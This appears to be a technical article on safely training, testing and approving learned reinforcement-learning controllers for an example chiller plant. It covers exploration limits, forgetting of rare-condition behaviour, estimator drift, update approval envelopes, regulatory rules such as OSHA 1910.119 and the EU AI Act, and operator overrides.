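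The comparison has to use trials at new setpoints. Chan and colleagues tested two Gaussian-process critics that behaved very differently in control, even though each critic's 95% ranges contained 94% of the recorded results left out of its training.

Searching over many candidates also weakens the protection. Chan and colleagues point out that a lower estimate three standard deviations below the prediction is right 99.87% of the time for one fixed action, but their controller compares several hundred. If 300 candidates had independent errors, there would be a 33% chance that at least one estimate was wrong, and the search tends to pick such candidates. Neighbouring actions usually share their errors, so the real chance is lower, but it can't be calculated from the 99.87% figure alone.

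### Planned tests

Engineers can obtain informative data more safely by planning small changes in advance, as they do when they fit a model for model predictive control. Smaller changes require longer tests. If the example plant alternates daily between two setpoints a degree apart, the difference in power is 10 kW. With a day-to-day variation of 15 kW, it takes 18 days at each setpoint for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Setpoints half a degree apart would need 72 days each.

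Shorter blocks can help because two blocks on the same afternoon have similar weather, but the first part of each block still reflects the previous setpoint. Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after every switch between BCOOLER and the rule-based controller. Discarding that much would leave two usable hours in a four-hour block.

Tests in the safe direction are useful too. If the normal setpoint is 7.0 °C, alternating it with 6.0 °C shows how one degree affects power and room temperature, and colder water cannot push a room over its limit. Eighteen days at 6.0 °C would give up about $430 of savings. The result applies to 8.0 °C only if the plant responds the same way above 7.0 °C as below it, so engineers should still raise the setpoint in steps and measure the effect of each one.

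Engineers should randomize the order of the blocks so that the hot days do not all fall on one setpoint. If a plant has several settings, engineers should vary each one independently so that they can distinguish the effects. For two settings with two levels each, that means running all four combinations.

### When to suspend exploration

Suspending exploration is a smaller step than handing the plant back to the existing controller. The learned policy stays in charge and makes only its cautious choice. For the example plant, sensible conditions would be:

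| Suspend exploration while | Reason |
|---|---|
| the hottest room is above 23.5 °C | little margin remains for a wrong prediction |
| the last exploratory change is under two hours old | its full effect may not have reached the rooms |
| an important measurement is missing | an estimated value could hide a warm room |
| a chiller is out of service | the plant may be unable to cool the building quickly |
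| the ensemble disagrees even about the current setpoint | conditions are unfamiliar |
| the existing controller is unavailable | nothing can take over after a mistake |

BCOOLER filled short gaps in its measurements with earlier readings. That is reasonable when the controller is holding the plant roughly steady, but an experiment near a limit should wait for a fresh reading.

These conditions also affect the data. If the controller tries 7.5 °C only when the rooms are cool, the records for that setpoint come mostly from mild weather. If the plant uses 40 kW less in those hours anyway, comparing averages would show a saving of 45 kW over 7.0 °C when the true saving is 5 kW. The log should therefore record whether exploration was allowed at each decision. Engineers can then compare the exploratory hours with hours when the controller was allowed to explore but, by chance, did not.

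## Preserving behaviour for rare conditions

A controller that explores only in mild hours gathers most of its data from ordinary operation. Months can pass without a heat wave, a start-up after a long shutdown or an equipment failure, but every update can still change how the policy would respond to them.

### How winter training changes a summer response

A neural network uses the same weights in all conditions, so a correction for one condition also changes its output in others. When this destroys an ability that the network had before, researchers call it forgetting. A policy with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the example plant's policy sets the water temperature $u$ from the outdoor temperature $T$ alone:

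$$u = 7.4 - 0.04\,T$$

It requests 7.0 °C when the outdoor temperature is 10 °C and 6.0 °C when it is 35 °C. The winter's data then show that 7.5 °C would be better at 10 °C. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output. Raising the setpoint by 0.5 °C at an outdoor temperature of 10 °C also raises it at 35 °C, by

$$0.5 \times \frac{1 + 10 \times 35}{1 + 10^2} \approx 1.7\ \text{°C}$$

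In the next heat wave, the policy requests 7.7 °C instead of 6.0 °C, and a room that would have been at 23.5 °C reaches about 24.4 °C. Keeping requests within 0.5 °C of an approved reference policy would cap this one at 6.5 °C.

The side effect depends on choices unrelated to the plant, such as how engineers scale the inputs. If they first subtract 20 from the outdoor temperature and divide by 10, the same winter correction lowers the 35 °C setpoint by about 0.1 °C. In a network with thousands of weights, nobody can predict the direction of such changes by inspection.

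The damage barely shows in average performance because rare conditions contribute so little to it. If the hottest room exceeds its limit for four hours on each of four afternoons a year, it is still within the limit 99.8% of the time. Energy use also falls, since the warmer water saves 5 kW in winter and about 17 kW in the heat wave. A fault that wastes energy is almost as hard to see. A policy that uses 100 kW too much during heat waves, which make up 1% of the year, adds only 1 kW to the annual average. Performance measured in winter does not include heat waves.

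### Drift and bursting in adaptive control

Control engineers met a similar problem decades before deep learning. An adaptive controller estimates a few parameters of the plant while running it, and adjusts its own settings to match. The estimates are reliable only if the inputs vary enough, a condition called persistent excitation. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, define it by requiring, for every starting sample $j$,

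$$\alpha I \ \le\ \sum_{i=j}^{j+N} \phi_i^\mathsf{T}\phi_i \ \le\ \beta I$$

where $\phi_i$ is the row of model inputs at sample $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The lower bound means that every window of $N+1$ samples must contain some information about every parameter.

A model of the example plant's power might be $\theta_1 + \theta_2(u-6)$, with inputs $\phi = (1,\ u-6)$, where $\theta_2$ is the effect of each degree on power. While the setpoint stays at 6.0 °C, the second input is zero, so the lower bound fails for $\theta_2$.

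When a setpoint barely varies, small disturbances can determine the estimate of its effect. Suppose the setpoint wanders by 0.05 °C either side of 6.0 °C, and an unrelated load rises and falls with it by 1 kW. The true effect of the setpoint on power is −10 kW per degree, but the estimate is +10 kW per degree. The model's predictions are still accurate near 6.0 °C. When the setpoint later moves to 9.0 °C, the model predicts 530 kW and the plant uses 470 kW, an error 60 times the size of the disturbance.

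Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves a general version of this result. Without excitation, an arbitrarily small disturbance can move the estimates to any wrong value. The later error depends on how wide a range of parameters the algorithm allows, and a smaller disturbance does not reduce this error. In the example, a wander of 0.005 °C and a disturbance of 0.1 kW would produce the same 60 kW error.

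If the controller also bases its settings on the wrong estimates, the loop can become unstable. The resulting oscillation provides the missing excitation, the estimates recover, and the plant settles until the estimates drift again. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, described such bursts in several widely used algorithms. According to Espana and Praly (1993), he attributed them to a lack of persistent excitation in the reference signals, in the presence of random disturbances.

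Slower learning does not necessarily preserve a controller's behaviour for rare conditions. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) discuss a slow drift into instability that occurs under adaptation but not in feedback systems with fixed parameters. A long calm period is therefore weak evidence that a learning controller is healthy.

### Estimator wind-up

To follow a plant that changes, an estimator has to give old data less weight. The usual method, exponential forgetting, multiplies the weight of all earlier data by a factor $\lambda$ at each new sample. For a single parameter, the estimator's uncertainty $P$, which is proportional to the variance of the estimate, follows

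$$P_{k+1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(P_k - \frac{P_k^2\phi_k^2}{\lambda + P_k\phi_k^2}\right)$$

When a sample carries no information, $\phi_k = 0$ and $P$ grows by a factor of $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, 500 such samples multiply $P$ by $0.99^{-500}$, or about 152, so the standard error grows about 12-fold. The example plant would reach this point after holding one setpoint for just over five days.

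This growth, called estimator wind-up, makes the estimator overreact to the next informative sample. If every sample included a one-degree change, $P$ would settle at 0.01, and each new reading would correct the estimate by 1% of the prediction error. After 500 uninformative samples, $P$ is 1.52 and the correction is 61%. A reading that is 15 kW off because of the weather would then shift the estimated effect by about 9 kW per degree instead of 0.15. *Practical Issues in the Implementation of Self-Tuning Control* (Wittenmark and Åström, 1984) lists wind-up among the problems a working adaptive controller has to handle.

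Goel and colleagues note that engineers usually choose a $\lambda$ between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error. At 0.9999, 500 uninformative samples raise $P$ by only 5%, but the estimator's memory is about 10,000 samples, or 104 days on the example plant. With no forgetting, persistent excitation drives $P$ to zero and the estimator almost stops adapting.

### Learning only from informative data

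A dead zone is the simplest protection against drift. The estimator ignores any prediction error smaller than a threshold, which engineers set above the expected disturbance. Tsakalis tested one on a simulated first-order plant that alternated between long periods with a weak reference signal and short periods with a strong one. With ordinary adaptation, the output showed bursts each time the strong signal returned. The dead zone greatly reduced these bursts but worsened tracking whenever the signal was strong.

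On the example plant, a dead zone for single-day readings would have to be wider than 15 kW, so it would also hide the 10 kW effect of a one-degree change. Averaging readings over several days would allow a narrower zone. Tsakalis also shows that dead zones lose their guarantee if the plant's parameters drift during a quiet period, because the change can't be detected from the measurements until excitation returns.

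Directional forgetting discards old information only where new information replaces it. If the example plant holds 7.0 °C for a month, its estimator updates the base power and keeps its old estimate of the effect per degree. *Adaptive FRIT-based Recursive Robust Controller Design Using Forgetting Factors* applies directional forgetting to an artificial muscle, after finding that exponential forgetting could make the controller unstable without persistent excitation. *Discrete-time Two-Layered Forgetting RLS Identification under Finite Excitation* (2025) combines exponential and directional forgetting so that the uncertainty stays bounded even if the excitation lasts only a limited time.

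Engineers can also stop adaptation when the data carry too little information. For example, a nightly training run could skip the critic's update if the setpoint had varied by less than 0.5 °C since the last one.

Ordinary neural network training keeps no uncertainty matrix $P$, so it avoids the windup described above, but the network's weights can still drift. Stopping adaptation when the data are uninformative solves only part of the problem. Varied setpoints during winter produce data that are informative about winter, and a network that learns from them can still lose its response to hot weather.

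### Forgetting in deep reinforcement learning

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) distinguishes close situations, which a learner meets as soon as fine-tuning starts, from far ones, which it reaches only later. In the experiments, training on the close situations quickly ruined behaviour in the far ones.

In one test, a robot arm had to complete four tasks in sequence. The pretrained policy could do the last two, pulling out a peg and pushing an object around a wall, but not the first two, using a hammer and pushing an object. During ordinary fine-tuning, it forgot the last two while learning the first two, and ended up no better than a policy trained from scratch. When fine-tuning also penalized changes to the policy's responses in stored situations from the last two tasks, it completed all four in 80% of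 attempts.

A large pretraining data set did not prevent forgetting either. In the dungeon game NetHack, the initial policy had been trained to imitate 115 billion recorded steps and scored over 5,000 points, but it rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score, which did not recover. The best method for retaining earlier behaviour raised the score above 10,000.

After 100,000 steps of robot training, the policy still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions for pushing an object around a wall, but its success rate had fallen to zero. A policy can therefore agree closely with the old one on average and still fail completely. The robot eventually relearned the task, but with a different policy, so the original skill had given it little help.

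These are games and simulated robots. In a game, an agent reaches the later levels only after mastering the early ones, but a plant faces hot weather in August however well its controller performs. If the controller has forgotten how to handle heat, it has to relearn during the heat wave, while the building is occupied.

Newer work gives little direct evidence on rare conditions. Li and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a continual-learning problem and measure forgetting by the largest drop in average return. They advise preserving the policy when it outperforms the data. This may be right on average, but following it could remove the only records of a heat wave. Cho and colleagues tested a penalty schedule in 2026 that reduces the pull towards the offline policy to zero. If the pull reached zero by April, the penalty would offer no protection during a heat wave in August.

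The water-plant study by Janjua and colleagues has the same gap. Their predictor that kept learning followed the change from November to December better than a frozen one, but they scored it on current data, so the results don't show whether it would still have predicted the spring thaw.

### Replaying old records

The simplest protection is to keep old records in the replay buffer, the store from which training draws its samples. If 1% of the example plant's 70,000 decisions over two years fall in heat waves, the records contain about 700 heat-wave decisions.

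| Source of a training batch of 256 | Expected heat-wave records |
|---|---|
| Two years of records, drawn uniformly | 2.6 |
| Half from those records, half from the current winter | 1.3 |
| Two years of records, with a 10% heat-wave quota | 26 |
| Last 30 winter days | 0 |

Uniform sampling leaves about 8% of batches with no heat-wave records. Stratified sampling fixes this by giving each type of condition its own quota. The buffer of recent winter days cannot fill a heat-wave quota, because its heat-wave records have already been deleted. Deleting them is not necessary to save storage, since two years of records take up about 17 megabytes at 62 numbers per decision, as in BCOOLER's model.

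A quota repeats the rare records without adding new ones. At 10%, training draws each heat-wave record about 11 times as often as an ordinary one. The 700 records cover only about seven days and perhaps two heat waves, so a network can memorise them instead of learning a general response to heat. A six-hour chiller failure would leave 24 records, and a 10% quota would use each about once per batch. For such events, it is better to use a smaller quota and add training data from a simulator.

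Replay also cannot show how 7.0 °C would perform in a heat wave if the existing controller always held 6.0 °C.

### Penalising changes to weights or outputs

Wołczyk and colleagues compared replay with three penalties that hold a policy near its pretrained version. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights:

$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is a pretrained weight and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old policy's outputs depend on it. This needs no old data during fine-tuning. It beat ordinary fine-tuning overall, but the other methods that suited each task consistently did better.

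The other two penalties compare outputs. Kickstarting measures the KL divergence between the old and new policies in the situations the new policy currently encounters. It worked best on NetHack but failed completely on the robot tasks, where it held the new policy to the old policy's poor behaviour in the early stages. On the example plant in winter, it would discourage a useful change from 7.0 to 7.5 °C and would not compare the two policies for hot weather.

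Behaviour cloning on stored states makes the comparison in situations that engineers choose. They save the states from past heat waves, attach the trusted policy's setpoint to each, and penalise the new policy for departing from it. For a policy that outputs a single setpoint, the squared difference can replace the KL divergence. In the two-weight example, training could then satisfy both requirements with

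$$u = 8.1 - 0.06\,T$$

which gives 7.5 °C at an outdoor temperature of 10 °C and still gives 6.0 °C at 35 °C.

Wołczyk and colleagues applied these penalties only to the policy and left the critic free to change. A controller without a separate policy network, such as BCOOLER, would need protection for the critic itself, which these experiments did not test.

### Separate policies and frozen fallbacks

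Another option is to give each operating mode its own policy, so that training in one mode cannot change the weights for another. The water plant that Janjua and colleagues studied has clearly separate modes. Water flows forward through the filters in normal production, but during cleaning it flows backward for a couple of minutes and the range of valid sensor readings changes.

Luo and colleagues instead used one agent, BCOOLER, for both ordinary chilling and free cooling, in which some chiller plants can cool their water in cold weather without running the compressors. BCOOLER always produced settings for both modes, and the plant ignored those that did not apply. This kept the system simple, but training in one mode could still change the shared weights used in the other.

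Each separate policy has less data to learn from, and what it learns in one mode does not carry over to the others. Switching between policies could also make the setpoint jump back and forth, for example if one policy takes over above 30 °C outdoors and the temperature hovers around that point. Switching to that policy at 31 °C and back at 28 °C would prevent this, and the move limit should still apply when the policy changes.

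The plant may not need a learning policy for a condition as rare as a heat wave. The example plant could return to the existing controller's 6.0 °C whenever the forecast exceeds 32 °C. If such weather lasts 88 hours a year and the learned policy would have saved 10 kW during those hours, the switch costs about $88 a year. The real loss is probably smaller, because hot afternoons leave little constraint margin for savings.

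Switching to the existing controller under listed conditions is better than relying on a penalty or a quota alone, because no update can change that controller. Its weakness is the list, since some conditions are hard to recognise. A heat wave is easy to identify from a forecast, but a half-closed valve may look like ordinary operation until a room gets warm. Old states and output penalties are still useful for conditions that are neither familiar nor on the list.

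### When old records no longer describe the plant

Keeping old data can be harmful when the plant has changed. Suppose the example plant's old records all come from 6.0 °C with clean heat exchangers, when it used 500 kW. Fouling has since raised power by 5%, and all recent records come from 7.0 °C, where the plant now uses about 515 kW. A critic trained on both periods would estimate that each degree of warmer water increases power by 15 kW, when it actually reduces power by about 10 kW.

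Running at 6.0 °C one day a week solves this because it gives the critic data from both setpoints under the same fouling. Adding the date as an input does not, because the setpoint and the date changed together.

The plants in Luo and colleagues' experiments were changing, and engineers revised several times the software that turned BCOOLER's actions into equipment commands. The same recorded action could therefore have different effects before and after a revision. Luo and colleagues dropped the old controller's records to train on more varied actions, which also reduced this problem.

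That choice left BCOOLER with data from a much narrower range of weather, because both experiments ran during the transition between warm and cool seasons. Luo and colleagues argue that the varied weather in this period gave them more confidence that BCOOLER would generalise across the year. They did not test this through a full winter and summer, and the discarded records covered months in which BCOOLER had never been in control.

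Engineers can train the critic on recent, varied operation so that it learns the effects of actions, and use old data to preserve the policy's approved responses to stored heat-wave states. Those states do not depend on the old power readings, so they remain useful after fouling. If the sensors or units change, engineers must still correct the states before a network can use them.

The approved responses can also become wrong. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retaining a poor policy prevents improvement. If the example building gains a server room that needs 5.5 °C water in a heat wave, a penalty tied to 6.0 °C will push the controller back toward that temperature until engineers replace the stored setpoints.

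## Testing and approving an update before it controls the plant

A penalty for departing from approved heat-wave responses makes forgetting less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that a retrained policy can still handle a heat wave. Engineers therefore need to test each new version before it takes control. They also have to decide who approves it, which is difficult when training produces a new version every night.

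### From new data to full authority

A candidate update can pass through six stages, of which only the last two affect the plant.

| Stage | In the example plant | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | engineers check new readings before training | stuck or missing sensors, changed units |
| Recorded states | the candidate and the approved version process the same 70,000 decisions | unexpected changes in setpoint |
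| Rare-condition scenarios | a simulator runs a heat wave, a chiller failure and a lost sensor | forgotten responses, setpoints that keep climbing |
| Shadow mode | the candidate runs on live measurements for two days | faults in the connection to the plant |
| Limited trial | the candidate controls the plant on alternate days for four weeks | much higher power use, warm rooms |
| Full authority | the candidate becomes the approved version | slow deterioration |

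Data checks come first because a faulty reading can distort the training and the later tests. Suppose the thermometer in the example plant's hottest room sticks at 23.0 °C while the controller raises the water temperature from 7.0 to 7.5 °C. The critic learns that warmer water has no effect on comfort, and its predictions then match the false readings. Luo and colleagues made a checklist of the data faults they found at their first site, which made the checks at the second site much quicker. They still found some faults only by watching BCOOLER closely or noticing that it had lost control of the plant.

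The stored heat-wave states can serve as test cases only if the policy has not trained on them. The example plant's records may contain only two heat waves. If training uses both, passing the test shows little more than that the policy learned those examples. Keeping one heat wave out of training gives a fairer test but halves the policy's training data on heat.

CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for the purpose, where simple simulations allow quick repeats, then on realistic systems that include real control hardware, and only then in production. Even a crude simulator that includes only the 60-minute dead time and the 0.5 °C of room warming per degree will expose a policy that adds 0.25 °C to its own last setpoint at every decision. The simulated setpoint rises from 7.0 °C to 9.0 °C after eight decisions, or two hours.

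Shadow mode at this stage mainly tests software, so engineers should repeat it at length whenever the code around the policy changes. New weights in unchanged code need only a day or two in shadow mode.

The limited trial runs each version for 14 days. If power varies by 15 kW from day to day, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 5.7 kW and must exceed about 11 kW to be twice that. Four weeks is therefore enough to detect a very wasteful update but not to confirm a saving of 5 kW. Engineers should agree beforehand how they will judge the result. Evonik is taking this approach in a pilot in Singapore, according to a company announcement (GlobeNewswire, 2026). Imubit's software advises operators there while the two companies establish performance baselines, and Evonik will consider further deployment only after reviewing the results.

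Shadow mode and the trial together take 30 days, during which nightly training would produce 30 newer candidates. The full approval process therefore suits occasional changes to the approved version, but nightly updates need a shorter process.

### BCOOLER's model tests

BCOOLER's early models ignored the actions, but ordinary prediction error did not reveal this. To see why, suppose the example plant runs at 7.5 °C on one day in 20 and at 7.0 °C otherwise, and that three models differ only in the effect they assign to the warmer setpoint.

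| Predicted effect of 7.5 °C instead of 7.0 °C | Typical error in daily power |
|---|---|
| 5 kW less (correct) | 15.00 kW |
| no effect | 15.04 kW |
| 5 kW more | 15.16 kW |

The setpoint changes so rarely, and by so little, that ordinary variation accounts for almost all of the error. A model that gets the setpoint's effect backwards looks only 1% worse than the correct one, but a controller that relied on it would choose the wrong setpoint every time.

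BCOOLER's developers therefore tested whether a model predicted the right change when an action changed. They first listed cause-and-effect relations supported by both expert knowledge and the plant's records. Experts knew, for example, that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. To measure the effect, the developers compared records with similar weather. At a cooling load of about 200 tons (700 kW), two chillers used more energy than one, but at 800 tons they used less. The final list had a few dozen relations.

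Each test started from one recorded situation and changed a single action, keeping every other input fixed. In one test, the chillers had a setpoint of 42 °F, and the model had to predict how energy use would change if the setpoint moved half a degree up or down. The developers then compared the prediction with the change they expected.

Software eventually generated too many of these tests for anyone to inspect, so the developers combined them into one score:

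$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\mathbb{E}_{d}\,\frac{|\hat\Delta_{d,r}-\Delta_{d,r}|}{n_r}\right]$$

Here $\hat\Delta_{d,r}$ is the change the model predicts for relation $r$ in recorded situation $d$, $\Delta_{d,r}$ is the expected change, and $n_r$ puts relations with different units on a common scale. The inner average is over situations and the outer one is over relations. A lower score is better. For most relations, $n_r$ was the standard deviation of the expected trend, but the developers chose a constant by hand for energy use because most of its variation came from the weather.

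This score became the main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model. It also helped the developers choose a network design in which each group of predictions used its own set of inputs.

A model can have a good average score and still fail dangerously on one relation. Suppose the example plant has 30 relations and the approved model scores 0.15 on each. A candidate scores 0.10 on 29 of them and 1.0 on the last, because it no longer reflects that warmer water heats the hottest room in a heat wave. Its average is 0.13, which is better than the approved model's 0.15. Each relation that protects comfort or equipment should therefore have its own pass-or-fail test.

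The tests are also reliable only if the expected values are correct. If engineers replace the cooling coils, a model that has correctly learned the new behaviour will fail until they revise those values. Luo and colleagues also could not run different models side by side on the plant, so they could not check whether a better score led to larger savings.

If a controller has a separate policy network, as BCOOLER does not, the policy's outputs need the same kind of test, because a policy can respond wrongly even when its critic is right. In the example plant, engineers could raise the hottest room's reading from 22.5 to 23.8 °C, leave all other inputs alone, and reject any policy that responds with a higher water temperature.

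### What the approver should see

The person approving an update needs a short summary that shows its largest risks as well as its average benefit. For the example plant it might look like this:

| Item | Version 12 compared with version 11 |
|---|---|
| Where outputs differ | 7.5 instead of 7.0 °C on 62% of recorded decisions, all below 20 °C outdoors |
| Expected benefit | 3 kW less power on average (95% range: 4 kW more to 10 kW less) |
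| Smallest constraint margin | 0.35 °C in the hottest room, during a crowded event in May (version 11: 0.60 °C) |
| Failed tests | 1 of 30: the critic predicts no warming of the hottest room above 32 °C outdoors |
| Rollback version | version 11; existing controller also available |

The first row lists conditions because an average difference would hide them. Version 12 raises the setpoint by 0.31 °C on average. A policy that added 1.5 °C only in the hottest fifth of conditions would have nearly the same average but be far more dangerous.

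The benefit is uncertain, and version 12 might waste power. A 4 kW loss would cost about $67 a week, which an owner may accept for the chance of a saving. The margin is a more serious concern. The plant's move limit is based on having 0.5 °C of margin for mistakes that nobody can see yet, and the May event would leave only 0.35 °C. The approver could require the controller to return to 7.0 °C before large events.

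The failed test need not block the update if the existing controller takes over whenever the forecast exceeds 32 °C. But the approver should record this condition next to the approval, because otherwise someone may later remove the 32 °C rule without knowing that version 12 depends on it.

### Approving every update or approving an envelope

If an engineer spends ten minutes on each nightly update, the reviews take about 61 hours a year, and almost all of them end in approval. Suppose four of the year's 365 versions are harmful, and the automatic tests flag three of them along with 5% of the harmless versions, or 18. The engineer then sees 21 warnings, 18 of them false, and gets no warning about the fourth harmful version. Approving every update unread would be right on 361 nights, so experience gives the engineer little reason to read carefully.

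Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation unchecked, or to overlook what the system fails to flag. CISA warns that overreliance on AI can cause operators to overlook safety information that the AI has missed, and to lose their manual operating skills. This is the agencies' judgement, not a measurement of how often it happens in control rooms. They recommend training staff to check AI outputs against independent evidence, such as other sensors. In an update review, staff would check the power meter and room thermometers as well as the critic's forecasts.

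A plant can measure the problem directly by occasionally adding a deliberately faulty version to the review queue, locked so that it can't reach the plant. One a month gives 12 results a year. A reviewer who rejects all 12 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence, but a reviewer who approves several has clearly stopped checking.

The alternative is to approve an envelope, meaning a set of limits and tests within which updates take control automatically. In the example plant, the envelope could require that:

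- every setpoint stays within 0.5 °C of the approved reference policy;
- the candidate passes every comfort test and leaves at least 0.5 °C of predicted margin in all stored states;
- no more than one update takes control per day;
- the approval expires after three months.

Version 12 would fail the margin requirement, so it would go to an engineer. People then review only the exceptions, which are few enough to examine properly. This fits CISA's advice to bring in a person when a safety threshold, an independent sensor or a change of plant state shows the need, for AI that changes control logic. CISA also advises limiting AI's active control without a human in the loop, so an owner who allows automatic updates has to judge whether approving the envelope is enough human involvement.

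With an envelope, engineers make the judgement when they design it rather than when they review each update, so one design mistake affects every later update. For instance, warmer water removes less moisture from the air. If the example plant's engineers wrote tests for room temperature but forgot humidity, every nightly version could make the building damper and still pass. An experienced operator reviewing one of those updates might have noticed the problem.

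Approving the envelope should therefore involve more people and take more time than approving a single version. Operators know which conditions are missing from the records, maintenance staff know what wears the equipment, and safety staff know which assumptions the shutdown systems depend on. The engineer who trained the policy should not be the only one to approve the envelope. Once it is in force, an engineer can review a random sample of the automatic updates each month to look for harm that the tests do not cover. Any wider band, new action or new reference policy should go back to the whole group.

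### Do new weights count as a change to the plant?

Process plants already have formal procedures for approving modifications, called management of change. In the United States, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, requires them under standard 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The standard covers processes that hold listed chemicals above threshold quantities and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. It applies to many chemical units but not to a typical office chiller plant.

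Before any change to technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Affected workers must receive information and training before the changed process starts. The standard exempts only a "replacement in kind", defined as one that satisfies the design specification.

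The standard does not mention neural network weights and could plausibly apply to them in two ways. OSHA's non-mandatory guidance lists computer program revisions among equipment changes. If new weights are a program revision, every nightly update needs the full procedure, including operator training each morning. Alternatively, a new version of the policy could be exempt as a replacement in kind if it meets a design specification that defines the permitted inputs, outputs, limits and tests. The guidance gives this reading some support because it lets operators act within established parameters and requires a review only when they go outside them.

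The second reading works only if the specification is precise enough to test whether a version meets it. A specification such as "The policy shall save energy safely" would exempt any update from review. A prudent owner would put the envelope through management of change, train operators on the range of behaviour it allows, and get the site's safety department to agree in writing that updates inside it need no separate review. OSHA's guidance accepts a checklist and one authorised reviewer for minor, well-understood changes. This simpler process could cover versions that need an engineer's approval but stay near the reference.

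Trials need approval too, because OSHA counts experimentation as a change in process technology. OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and says each one should have a time limit because unmonitored changes tend to become permanent. A four-week trial outside the established limits should therefore have an end date, after which the controller automatically reverts to the approved version.

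IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, requires an analysis of the safety effects before anyone modifies a shutdown system. A learned supervisory policy is not normally part of that system, but if an updated policy runs a reactor closer to its trip temperature, the shutdown system may have to act more often than its designers assumed.

### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

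The EU AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act is therefore more likely to affect a waterworks than an office chiller plant. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk.

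The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation, but includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that only reduces a water works' pumping energy would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. One that doses a treatment chemical is harder to classify, because a wrong dose could make the water unsafe if separate safeguards failed to stop it.

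The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk requirements for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety legislation, the requirements will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Once the rules apply, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the procedure. For critical infrastructure, the provider, usually the system's developer, carries out the assessment without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, however, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.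 The Omnibus amended another part of Article 43 but left this exception in place.

The exception gives legal weight to a well-designed envelope. The European Commission's explanatory *Recital 128* requires the provider to have assessed the changes as well as determined them, so stating that the weights will change is unlikely to be enough. A provider could document the permitted range of setpoints, the training method, the tests and the stopping conditions, with evidence that versions at the edge of the range are still acceptable. A new purpose for the system, or a new software architecture that might affect compliance, would require a new assessment.

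Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort the inputs for future operation. The example plant has such a feedback loop if its controller tries 7.5 °C only in mild weather and then trains on the results, which make that setpoint look better than it is. The documentation for its envelope should therefore cover how engineers choose the training data as well as how far the setpoint may move.

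## Using operator overrides as protection and as training data

Tests before approval cannot cover every situation, so operators need a way to overrule the controller while it runs. Each override protects the plant temporarily and leaves a record that engineers may want to use for training.

### Four kinds of override

| Override | In the example plant | Protects against | Falls short when |
|---|---|---|---|
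| Veto one action | the operator rejects a move from 7.0 to 7.25 °C | one visibly wrong move | the controller makes the same request 15 minutes later |
| Substitute a value | the operator sets 6.0 °C until 17:00 | a need that the controller cannot measure | the value stays in force after the need has passed |
| Tighten a bound | the operator forbids setpoints above 6.5 °C until 18:00 | repeated errors in a known direction | the policy errs in the other direction |
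| Remove the controller | the existing controller takes over at 6.0 °C | faults that the operator cannot identify | the operator notices the fault late |

None of the four can stop warming from moves the controller has already made. If four upward moves of 0.25 °C have not yet taken effect, an operator who removes the controller when the hottest room is at 23.6 °C is too late to keep that room within its limit.

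Research on human intervention mostly avoids this problem. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) studied only "locally avoidable" accidents, which a person can prevent just before they happen. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) warns that its method does not suit tasks in which people cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. A chiller operator has plenty of time to react but must predict the danger an hour ahead.

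Workload also limits what operators can do. Spending one minute on each of the example plant's 96 daily decisions would take 1.6 hours a day, spread over every shift. Tightening a bound takes one action and covers the whole afternoon, so it is usually better than repeated vetoes. If the operator can't say what is wrong, removing the controller is safer than guessing at a bound.

Gamble and Gao report that operators at Google's data centres set the AI system's limits and could end AI control at any time, after which local rules took over without a sudden change in the cooling.

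Substituted values and temporary bounds should expire automatically. If an operator sets 6.0 °C on a Friday afternoon and forgets about it until Monday at 08:00, a plant that would otherwise have run at 7.5 °C wastes about 945 kWh, or $95.

### One override, four uses

On a mild Tuesday, the example plant's controller has held the water at 7.5 °C since 08:00, and the hottest room is at 23.25 °C. The operator knows that 200 visitors will arrive at 14:00, which the controller has no sensor or input to detect. At 13:00 the operator sets the water to 6.0 °C until 17:00. The colder water lowers the room to 22.5 °C before the crowd warms it by 1.2 °C, so it peaks at 23.7 °C instead of the 24.45 °C it would have reached with the water at 7.5 °C. The override was correct, and it covers 16 decisions.

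The simplest use is to exclude those 16 decisions from training. With $I_t = 1$ during an override and 0 otherwise, and $\ell_t$ the ordinary training loss for decision $t$, training minimises

$$\sum_t (1-I_t)\,\ell_t$$

The policy will request 7.5 °C again before the next event. If operators always take over before events, excluding the override periods also removes every crowded afternoon from the data, so the critic learns nothing about crowds.

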